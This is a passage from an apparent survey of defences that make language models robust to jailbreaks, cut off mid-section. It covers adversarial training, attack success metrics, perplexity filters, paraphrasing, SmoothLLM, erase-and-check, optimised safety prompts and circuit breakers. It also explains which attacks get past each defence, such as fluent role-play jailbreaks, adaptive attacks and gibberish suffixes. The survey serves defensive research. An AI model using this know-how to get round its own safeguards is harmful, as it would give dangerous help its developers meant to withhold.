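# Alternatives to adversarial training for making language models robust to harmful inputs

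## Harmful inputs, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. The skills that let it explain a chemical reaction or repair a program can also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Developers therefore add refusal training, ordinary fine-tuning on examples where the model declines a harmful request. Refusal training works well on requests that state their purpose plainly, but much less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to give help it was trained to refuse.

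The standard defence against harmful inputs is adversarial training, in which developers search for attacks on the model while training it, and train it on the attacks they find. This can be very expensive, and the model often remains vulnerable to attacks the search didn't find. Researchers have therefore tried defences that act on the prompt, the model's internal computations, its reasoning, the information it has learned, or the conversations and accounts around it. To compare these with adversarial training, we need to know exactly what adversarial training does and how to tell whether a defence works.

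### Why a disguised request gets an answer

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, trace jailbreaks to a tension between training a model to be helpful and training it to be harmless. On this account, a capable model follows instructions in almost any form but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand a request that looks little like anything it has learned to decline. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of attack on seven models from five developers, and its results are consistent with this explanation. Attacks that obscure a request's wording had the highest success rate and worked at least some of the time on every model. Model size, which ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters, did not predict robustness.

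Models also seem to keep their harmful abilities after they learn to refuse. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, cite earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). If so, a model learns little about how to stop once it has begun to comply. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, read the evidence as showing that fine-tuning largely suppresses harmful abilities rather than removing them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, say that an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach the activations that lead to harmful text. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token.

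A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same harmful request, even when the request is undisguised. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. With one answer per request, their strictest judge for this model found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, at an ordinary setting for randomness, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The researchers call this "probabilistic suppression". Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so half is probably too high, and the model is old.

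The concern here is with jailbreaks, which are easy to confuse with prompt injections. Many studies test both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user works against the intentions of the model's developer, and a prompt injection as one in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping that the model will read them and act against its own user. The difference matters for defences because a filter for dangerous content would not catch an injected instruction that asks for something innocent in itself, such as sending a file.

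### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The method comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misread a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

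Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image with the correct label y, δ is a change to the image from an allowed set S, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part holds the weights fixed and searches for the change that raises the loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Training alternates between the two, repeating the search after the weights are updated.

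If the loss on an image is small even at the worst δ, no allowed change fools the network on that image. This is a guarantee if the inner search finds the worst δ, and for images there is decent evidence that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, and none was much higher than the rest.

Text is harder, because nobody can change a word by one per cent. The inner search has to try out whole tokens. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the version for language models. With h for a harmful answer, r for a refusal, and u and v for a harmless request and its proper answer, it reads:

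$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(r \mid x^*) + \log\left(1 - p_\theta(h \mid x^*)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\right]$$

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in B} \; \log p_\theta(h \mid x')$$

The second line is the inner search, which finds the prompt x′ in a search space B that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first line trains the model to refuse that prompt, to give the harmful answer a lower probability, and to stay helpful on harmless requests.

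*HarmBench* (2024) is best known as a benchmark of attacks and defences, but it also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the text-based adversarial training method that later work most often compares against. R2D2 generates its attacks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. GCG needed about 20 minutes to build a single attack on a model of 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to run from scratch at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks in progress. Each step draws eight of them, improves each with five rounds of search against the current weights, and updates the model on the results. Every 50 steps, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training for 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. GCG attacks then succeeded 5.9% of the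 time on the trained model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat.

Another way round the slow search is to stop searching over text. A model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, before doing anything else, and vectors do allow small nudges. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings. Fu and Wang prove, for a much simplified transformer on regression problems, that training against larger perturbations of this kind tightens a bound on the error under attacks on the input itself, which goes some way to explaining why the trick carries over to real prompts. Latent adversarial training goes deeper and perturbs the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues split the model into a part f that turns text into activations and a part g that turns activations into an answer:

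$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\left(g(f(x)+\delta),\, h\right), \qquad \min_\theta \; L\left(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, r\right)$$

The attacker searches for the bounded perturbation δ that best steers the model toward the harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse despite it. In the jailbreak experiments, the attacker applied perturbations at four layers spread through the network.

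Latent adversarial training is a form of adversarial training, like R2D2, although it changes the model's internal activations. During training, both methods search for the input or internal state that does the most harm to the current model, and then train the model against it. Fine-tuning activations on a fixed set of harmful texts is a different approach because it involves no such search.

### What it costs

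Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 needs 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training. Their own combination of embedding and latent attacks needs nine times as many as refusal training, and on Llama 2 it matched or beat R2D2 on nearly every measure. The objection that adversarial training takes too much compute therefore holds for methods that search over text, but is much weaker for methods that search over vectors.

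The loss of ordinary ability from adversarial training varies widely. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, while a comparable model scored 6.5. Llama 3 8B scored 61.3% on a broad knowledge test after latent adversarial training, compared with 63.9% after plain refusal training. The largest recent loss came from CHASE, which trains one language model to rewrite harmful requests and another to refuse the rewrites that worked. The refusing model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. It refused none of 100 everyday harmless requests, but it refused more harmless requests that were framed as fiction or role-play. The model's own refusal of harmless requests is called over-refusal.

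The most serious criticism of adversarial training is that its protection transfers poorly to attacks unlike those used in training. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack in *HarmBench*, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, especially those in which a second language model rewrites the request. Zou and colleagues make the same criticism, and in their tests R2D2 let through an average of 31.7% of attacks, compared with 9.8% for their own method. Training against a more varied attacker, as CHASE does, improves transfer, but only partly. Markasserithodi and colleagues measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. CHASE reduced the mean score by 43.2% across five kinds of attack absent from training, whereas a defender trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise as well. Against an attack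 that reads each refusal and tries again, the reduction was only 20% to 28%, and a set of older handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

### Why anyone still defends it

Adversarial training has held up better under hostile testing than almost anything else, though the evidence comes from images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied largely on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which blocks the search for an attack without removing the weakness. New attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, close to the 46% they had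 reported.

The lesson Nasr and colleagues draw for language models is that training on attacks prepared in advance fails as soon as the attacks change, and that only optimising attacks inside the training loop has given real robustness. They add that this robustness is limited to the kinds of attack the loop searches over. Athalye and colleagues noted the same limit for images, where training against one measure of distortion gave little protection under another, and found the method hard to scale to large image collections. The 47% accuracy under attack is also low compared with the roughly 95% that an ordinary network achieves on the same kind of image with no attacker present.

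It is doubtful how much of this carries over to text. The guarantee requires a well-defined set of allowed changes and a search that finds the worst of them. For an image, the set is every picture within a small distance of the original. For a harmful request, it would have to be every way of asking for the same thing, and no one can specify that set. The search methods for text are also weaker. By Nasr and colleagues' figures, a standard GCG run uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune 20 tokens, yet skilled people still routinely find jailbreaks that automated searches miss. The image results are a good reason to distrust defences that have never faced an attacker who knows about them, but a much weaker reason to expect adversarial training to solve the problem for language.

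### Attack success rates

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate: the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, within a stated number of attempts. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the name misleads, because the rate counts goals and not attacks. Two versions are common, and Luo and Han set them out side by side. Write D for the set of goals, N for the number of attempts at each goal, and I for a judge's verdict on one attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure:

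$$\text{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I(d,n)}{|D| \cdot N} \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{@N} = \frac{\sum_{d}\max_{n} I(d,n)}{|D|}$$

The first is the average over all attempts. The second counts a goal as lost if any of the N attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

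If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, five attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one succeeds about 67% of the time. An attack success rate of either 20% or 67% can therefore be accurate for the same defence and attack, depending on whether it is measured per attempt or over five attempts.

The formula makes a strong assumption that attempts are independent. If a model always answers one goal in five and never answers the rest, the attack succeeds on 20% of goals whether the attacker tries once or five times. An attacker who learns from each refusal, on the other hand, may do better than the formula predicts. Readers need results for each goal to tell which case applies, but studies seldom report them.

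Published comparisons can mislead when attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one scored 31%. The study had sampled 392 answers per goal for the new attack and one for the established attack. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts produce at least one success about 98% of the time. They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier survey had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge.

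The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored a family of translation-based attacks in two ways. Checking for the absence of refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model with a proper marking scheme gave 2.7%. When they read the final answers for one of the three models, 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge that is reasonably accurate overall can still distort a comparison between models. If α is the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful, the expected measurement is tα + f(1 − α). Because t and f can differ between models, two models with a true success rate of 50% can be measured at 46% and 60% by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each.

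A low attack success rate doesn't show on its own that a defence is useful, since a defence that blocks everything would also achieve a rate of zero. A study should therefore also report the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests or answers that the defence blocks. It should also report over-refusal and general ability, because adversarial training tends to worsen both.

### Who is attacking, and with what

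Static attacks are fixed in advance, usually taken from a public collection, while adaptive attacks change in response to the defence under test. A defence may score well on static attacks only because it has learned to recognise a well-known list. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack shows that a defence can be beaten, but no number of failed attacks shows that it can't.

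The success rate within a fixed number of attempts can hide differences in the effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies at once and another that gives in on the tenth try. Attacks on both have a 100% success rate within ten attempts. The paper proposes measuring the computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. By that measure, going from a model with half a billion parameters to one with 7 billion multiplied the computation needed for a gradient attack by 20, but for an attack with ready-made templates by only 2.8. The template attack needed less computation to begin with, so the larger model would offer little extra protection against an attacker who chose the more efficient method.

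Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that defenders should aim to make attacks require more resources than they are worth. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day. This stricter view seems right where a single successful attack would be disastrous, or where an attacker can find a jailbreak once and share it, though making attacks harder still deters casual users.

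An attack's success also depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The weakest attacker sees only the model's text output, a stronger one also sees the probabilities the model gives to each possible token, and the strongest has the weights and can read every activation and compute gradients. Keeping the weights private does not entirely prevent gradient attacks, because an attacker can prepare one on an open model and try it on a closed one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this, using a second open model in place of the closed one, the attack succeeded on 15% of the goals within ten steps.

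When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the safety instructions, filters and monitoring, since these are separate text or software. The only defences they can't leave out are those built into the weights, such as refusal training, adversarial training, rerouting harmful activations and removing knowledge. But they can train the model further, which may bring back what the developer suppressed.

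Luo and Han divide the path from training to answer into six stages at which a defence can act. The table adds a seventh, for defences that operate beyond a single conversation.

| Where the defence acts | What it does | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Changes the weights so that the model refuses, or cannot give, harmful help | Stays in place, but further training may undo it |
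| Input guard | Checks the prompt and blocks it | The user can leave it out |
| Input modification | Adds safety instructions or rewrites the prompt | The user can leave it out |
| Inference | Reads or steers activations, or alters the choice of tokens, while the model runs | The user can leave it out |
| Output refinement | Revises the answer before the user sees it | The user can leave it out |
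| Output guard | Judges the answer together with the prompt and blocks it | The user can leave it out |
| Across conversations | Looks for patterns of misuse and acts on accounts | Does not apply, since no provider sees the traffic |

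## Filtering and rewriting the prompt

Defences that filter or rewrite the prompt leave the model's weights alone, so a developer can put them in front of any model, including one that another company runs. Most date from 2023 and 2024, when the main concern was GCG, an attack that typically adds a string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested several simple defences against GCG because adversarial training seemed to require too much compute. They also tried a substitute that needed less compute, fine-tuning a model on handwritten attacks, but it changed GCG's success rate by no more than a percentage point, while simple filters worked far better, at least against gibberish.

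### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of n tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

where the probability inside the product is the one the model gives to each token after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. Fluent text scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before. A GCG suffix scores high because the search picks tokens for their effect on the target model, and nothing in the search rewards readable text. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite an earlier finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold.

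Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score in a collection of plain harmful requests, then attacked five small open models. On Vicuna, a chat model from 2023 with little safety training, GCG succeeded 79% of the time without a filter. With the filter, at most 1% of the attacked prompts got through on any model. A stricter version scored each window of ten tokens separately, so that a fluent opening could not offset a gibberish ending. It caught every attacked prompt. The filter needs only one scoring pass, but the plain version blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed version about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter used alone. Attackers who knew about the filter nearly always got past the plain version, but got past the windowed one at most about a third of the time.

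The score depends on wording and has little to do with meaning. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2, an early language model, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The typing error raises the score far more than reversing the meaning. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also score high, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). That study tested the filter on instructions planted in emails, where it again worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones.

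The perplexity filter therefore has nothing to detect in a fluent jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the jailbreaks were ordinary prose, such as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. The filter flagged none in 3,000 trials, even though nobody had adapted the prompts to avoid it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) found that, of the defences it compared, the filter was the strongest against GCG but useless against Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in readable language.

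### Paraphrasing

A developer can also rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. In paraphrasing, a second model rewords the prompt and the main model answers the new version. The rewording is meant to remove the gibberish while keeping the prompt's meaning.

When Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for plain harmful requests with no attack. On Guanaco, another open model, it fell from 96% to 33%, against 31% for plain requests. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of plain harmful requests. Paraphrasing turns a disguised request back into a plain one, so the defense then depends on whether the model refuses plain requests. Most of the small gain on Alpaca probably came from the paraphraser sometimes declining to rewrite a harmful prompt.

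Paraphrasing requires one extra model call, and in this experiment the quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by about 10% to 15%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the paraphraser sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and the main model then replied to that answer. The researchers also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser could get an attack through it.

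A gentler variant keeps every word but randomly splits some words into smaller tokens than usual. This reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. However, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse text tokenized in the usual way and did so less reliably when the tokenization changed.

Newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably than Vicuna or Alpaca did, which should help any defence that uncovers a disguised request. But part of a low attack success rate is then due to the model rather than the defence. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* for measuring only the improvement over the undefended model. They tested defences that need no retraining against nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 4B, and found that the benefit varied greatly with the model and the attack. Some defences substantially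 increased over-refusal or delay, or made the model much less useful.

### SmoothLLM: ten copies and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that GCG suffixes are brittle. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random was often enough to make the attack fail. SmoothLLM uses this brittleness in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
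2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Run a judge on each answer to decide whether it is harmful, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the answers that agrees with the majority, chosen at random.

The vote matters because one scrambled copy may leave the attack intact. Suppose there are ten copies, the changes disrupt the attack in each with probability 0.8, and at least six disrupted copies are needed for a safe result. If the copies fail independently, the chance of a safe result is

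$$\sum_{t=6}^{10} \binom{10}{t}\, 0.8^{t}\, 0.2^{10-t} \approx 0.967$$

Voting raises the defence's success rate from 80% to about 97%. SmoothLLM's own rule counts a tie as safe, so five disrupted copies are enough and the success rate rises to 99.4%.

In the original experiments, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2 without the defense. With more than six copies and random character swaps, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies with 10% of characters changed were enough to reduce Vicuna's rate to 13.9%. The method only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but it reduced the rate much more on GPT-3.5. It also hurt ordinary performance. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. The model also has to answer once per copy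 for every prompt, including harmless ones.

Robey and colleagues offer a certificate, a proof that the defence succeeds with at least a stated probability, provided the suffix is "k-unstable". This means the attack works while fewer than k of the suffix's characters have changed, and always fails once k or more have. One can calculate the chance that a single copy is disrupted from k, the lengths of the prompt and suffix, and the number of changed characters, then use it in place of 0.8 in the sum above.

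Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the condition on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. Attack success decays smoothly as more characters change, with no point at which it drops to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, their fitted curve is

$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\, e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

which levels off at 1.3% however many characters change. They replace the strict condition with a looser one, under which an attack with at least k changed characters may still work with a small probability ε. For ε = 0.05 the curve gives k = 6, and about ten copies then suffice for a 95% guarantee against attacks of this sort. The new certificate is more honest, but it rests on a curve that someone has to measure for each attack and model, and an attacker is free to bring an attack that nobody has measured.

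Random edits are less effective against a fluent, rephrased request than against a gibberish suffix. The suffix depends on its exact characters, so each edit has a new chance of breaking it, but changing a few letters in a fluent jailbreak leaves its meaning readable in every copy. All ten copies then make nearly the same request, and the model will tend to answer all of them or none.

The random edits are independent of each other, so the formula is correct for a prompt whose own chance of disruption is 0.8. But 0.8 might be an average over many prompts. If the edits disrupt eight prompts in ten in every copy and never disrupt the other two, the vote protects against 80% of them, the same as a single copy would. And if the edits disrupt a particular fluent prompt only 20% of the time, the chance of disrupting at least six copies out of ten is about 0.6%. A majority vote amplifies whatever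 the typical copy does, so it increases the risk when the typical copy gives a harmful answer. Kumarappan and Mehrotra caution that their assumption of roughly independent effects may fail for attacks that exploit the structure of language.

Pratap and colleagues found in 2026 that character noise raised the success rate of fluent jailbreaks. This fits the splitting experiment, where disturbing the text also weakened the refusal. Judging errors can also explain part of such an increase, since Robey and colleagues noticed that several judges count a confused reply to a badly scrambled prompt as a jailbreak. Under either explanation, the noise gives no protection against this kind of attack.

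The obvious fix is to change words instead of letters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) still uses multiple copies and a vote, but it makes each copy by paraphrasing, summarising, translating or otherwise rewriting the prompt. This works better against readable attacks that depend on a particular phrasing. It can't help when the harm lies in the prompt's meaning, which the rewrites are designed to preserve. The 2026 audit found that the method's assumption fails on fluent jailbreaks too.

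### Erase-and-check and what its certificate covers

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a simpler method with a much firmer guarantee. It uses a safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the method blocks the prompt.

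Take a harmful request of 12 tokens followed by 20 tokens of gibberish, with d set to 20. The last version checked is the original 12-token request with nothing attached. If the filter would have caught that request by itself, the method must catch the attacked prompt, whatever the gibberish was and however the attacker found it. For harmful requests P and any added suffix α of at most d tokens, the theorem states:

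$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[\text{filter}(P)\right]$$

The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is a lower bound on its detection rate under attack. That bound was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100%, on 120 test requests, with a small classifier trained for the task. With d set to 20, the method passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the classifier. The classifier's figures overstate how well it would do on other requests, because its training and test requests came from the same collection.

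An attacker can also put the extra tokens in the middle of the request or scatter them through it. The guarantee covers both cases, but the method must then check every possible block or subset of tokens, and the number of subsets grows very quickly. With the small classifier, allowing for two scattered tokens took a third of a second per prompt, while allowing for six took 28 seconds. Each additional check also adds to the chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. Kumar and colleagues offer a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but it doesn't provide the guarantee.

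The certificate does not cover additions longer than d or requests that the filter misses in their plain form, which for Llama 2 was 8% of them. Its largest gap is reworded requests, because the theorem assumes that the original request appears word for word in the longer prompt. Rewording adds nothing for the method to erase, and no shortened version will match a text that the filter was known to recognise. When Pratap and colleagues ran erase-and-check on their fluent jailbreaks, which the theorem does not cover, the attack success rate was exactly the same at every erasure depth.

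### Safety instructions and optimised prompts

A developer can also add text to the prompt without changing what the user wrote. The simplest addition is a safety instruction in the system prompt, the text that the developer places before the conversation. A related method, the self-reminder, wraps the user's request in a reminder to behave responsibly. Neither needs an extra model call.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested adding a defensive instruction to the prompt in about the easiest setting possible, where the only forbidden output was the word "purple". An instruction not to write the word stopped 86.3% of prepared attacks on the chat version of Llama 2, but almost none on two other models. Once the attacks were adapted to the instruction, it stopped almost none on Llama 2 either. An instruction that can't reliably keep one word out of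 an answer seems unlikely to keep out a whole category of dangerous advice.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, search for a better addition by computer. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) borrows the min-max problem from adversarial training, but adjusts a 20-token suffix s and keeps the model's weights θ fixed. With r for a refusal, h for a harmful answer and A(x) for the jailbroken versions of a request x, the problem is:

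$$\min_{s} \; -\log p_\theta(r \mid x^*, s), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)} \; \log p_\theta(h \mid x', s)$$

The search ran for 500 steps on Llama 2 7B, using 25 harmful requests and three types of attack (GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks). Every 50 steps it selected the jailbreak that worked best against the current suffix, and in between it swapped tokens in the suffix to make refusal more likely. The search takes a few hours, and the finished suffix can be used with other models.

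On GPT-4, the suffix cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6%. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers, reducing MT-Bench scores from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4 and from 6.57 to 5.96 for Vicuna. When attackers could optimise against the suffix, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose only from 16% to 20%.

These figures come from the same three families of attack that the search used. On six attacks from *HarmBench*, four of them new to RPO, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. In 2026, Luo and Han measured an average relative reduction of just 2.2% on other attacks. Like adversarial training, RPO protects well against the attacks its search covered and less well against others. It is also more limited than adversarial training, because its 20 tokens can only encourage refusals that the model has already learned. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against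 Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) reviews later methods, some of which give the search more freedom by optimising continuous embeddings instead of words.

### The harm is in the meaning and the answer

Zhou and colleagues compared most of these defences on 100 harmful requests, using Llama Guard, a trained classifier, as the judge. The table gives the attack success rate against each one, and against a defence that places a few examples in the prompt.

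| Defence | GCG on Vicuna | PAIR on Vicuna | Handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna | PAIR on GPT-4 | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 82% | 79% | 50% | None |
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 81% | 79% | 43% | One scoring pass |
| Paraphrasing | 4% | 25% | 15% | 35% | One model call |
| SmoothLLM | 1% | 47% | 64% | 25% | Several full answers |
| Examples in the prompt | 1% | 27% | 41% | 10% | A longer prompt |
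| RPO | 0% | 16% | 70% | 6% | 20 tokens |

All the defences nearly eliminate GCG, although none reliably stops attacks written in readable language. On GPT-4, a few examples worked almost as well as the optimised suffix. Paraphrasing was by far the best defence against handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna, probably because it removes much of the elaborate framing they rely on.

The methods fail on fluent requests because they remove or disrupt a disguise but rely on something else to recognise harm. Paraphrasing and RPO rely on the model's refusal training, and erase-and-check relies on the safety filter. SmoothLLM needs a judge that can tell whether an answer is harmful, and a developer with a reliable judge could run it on the answer to the original prompt and avoid the other nine calls. Consistent with this, Pratap and colleagues found that, within a given type of attack, the choice of model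 mattered more than the choice of defence.

A prompt filter runs before the model answers, so even one that understood meaning perfectly could not check the answer for harm. Someone who asks how a type of lock works may be a locksmith, a novelist or a burglar, and all three may send the same prompt. Whether the exchange does harm depends largely on whether the answer explains the principle or gives a working procedure for opening a particular door.

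There is still a decent case for using some of these methods. Jain and colleagues suggest using a perplexity score to flag prompts for closer inspection or to help identify malicious users, where a false positive does less damage than wrongly blocking a request. Robey and colleagues note that SmoothLLM needs 20 queries or fewer to defeat a suffix that took GCG hundreds of thousands of queries to produce. This greatly favors the defender, but only against attackers who use gibberish. An attacker can copy a fluent jailbreak from a public website with almost no effort.

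Overhead is also a bigger problem for agents, which are models that plan, use tools and act over many steps. Mia and colleagues note that a defence's overhead can recur at each step, so a defence that makes ten copies of a prompt may have to do so for every prompt in a long task. They also found that an agent's final response can be safe while its planning, memory or use of tools remains unsafe.

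## Training a model to disrupt its own harmful representations

People can disguise a harmful request in countless ways, but the answers they want have much more in common. Working instructions for making a poison contain much the same steps whether the request was a plain question, a short story or a question followed by gibberish. In 2024, Zou and colleagues used this idea to train models to break down while producing harmful text, whatever the prompt. They call this circuit breaking, after the switch that cuts the power when a fault occurs. Their main version, representation rerouting, grew out of RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge.

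### Harmful answers as training data

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep it producing harmful text through the whole answer, and a defence has a chance to interrupt at every token.

Zou and colleagues also argue that the activations behind a harmful answer are independent of the attack that elicited it. If so, developers need only collect harmful answers on the subjects of concern, which is much easier than anticipating every prompt that might elicit them. The case for the method depends heavily on this independence, which may not hold, because two prompts might lead to the same text through different activations.

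Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, written by an uncensored language model. Zou and colleagues removed examples that closely resembled the requests in *HarmBench*, which they used for testing. The retain set contains text that the model should keep handling as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful.

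Llama 3 already refused most plain harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues adjusted its training data in two ways. They included refusals in the retain set so that training would not damage them. They also deleted the request from some harmful examples and kept only the harmful answer. A harmful request may put such a model into a refusing state even when a harmful answer is attached, and the activations that training is meant to disrupt then never appear.

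### The two losses

Each training step runs the same text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the copy in training, then compares their activations. Let a be the original model's activations on harmful text and a′ the trained model's, and let b and b′ be the same for text from the retain set. The two losses are:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{a \cdot a'}{\|a\|\,\|a'\|}\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|b - b'\|_2$$

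The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose the original activations on a harmful text are just (3, 4), a vector of length 5. At the start of training both copies are identical, so the cosine is 25/25 = 1. If training moves the vector to (4, 3), the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96, and the loss has barely fallen. If training moves it to (−4, 3), the cosine is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0, and the activations have no component in the original direction.

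The maximum with zero, known as a ReLU, keeps training from pushing the activations past a right angle. The opposite vector, (−3, −4), has a cosine of −1, but its loss is also 0. The cosine also ignores length, so (6, 8) would still have a cosine of 1. The retain loss is stricter because it measures distance. Moving a harmless text's activations from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives a loss of about 1.4, and moving them to (6, 8) gives a loss of 5.

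The total loss shifts its weight from one part to the other over T training steps:

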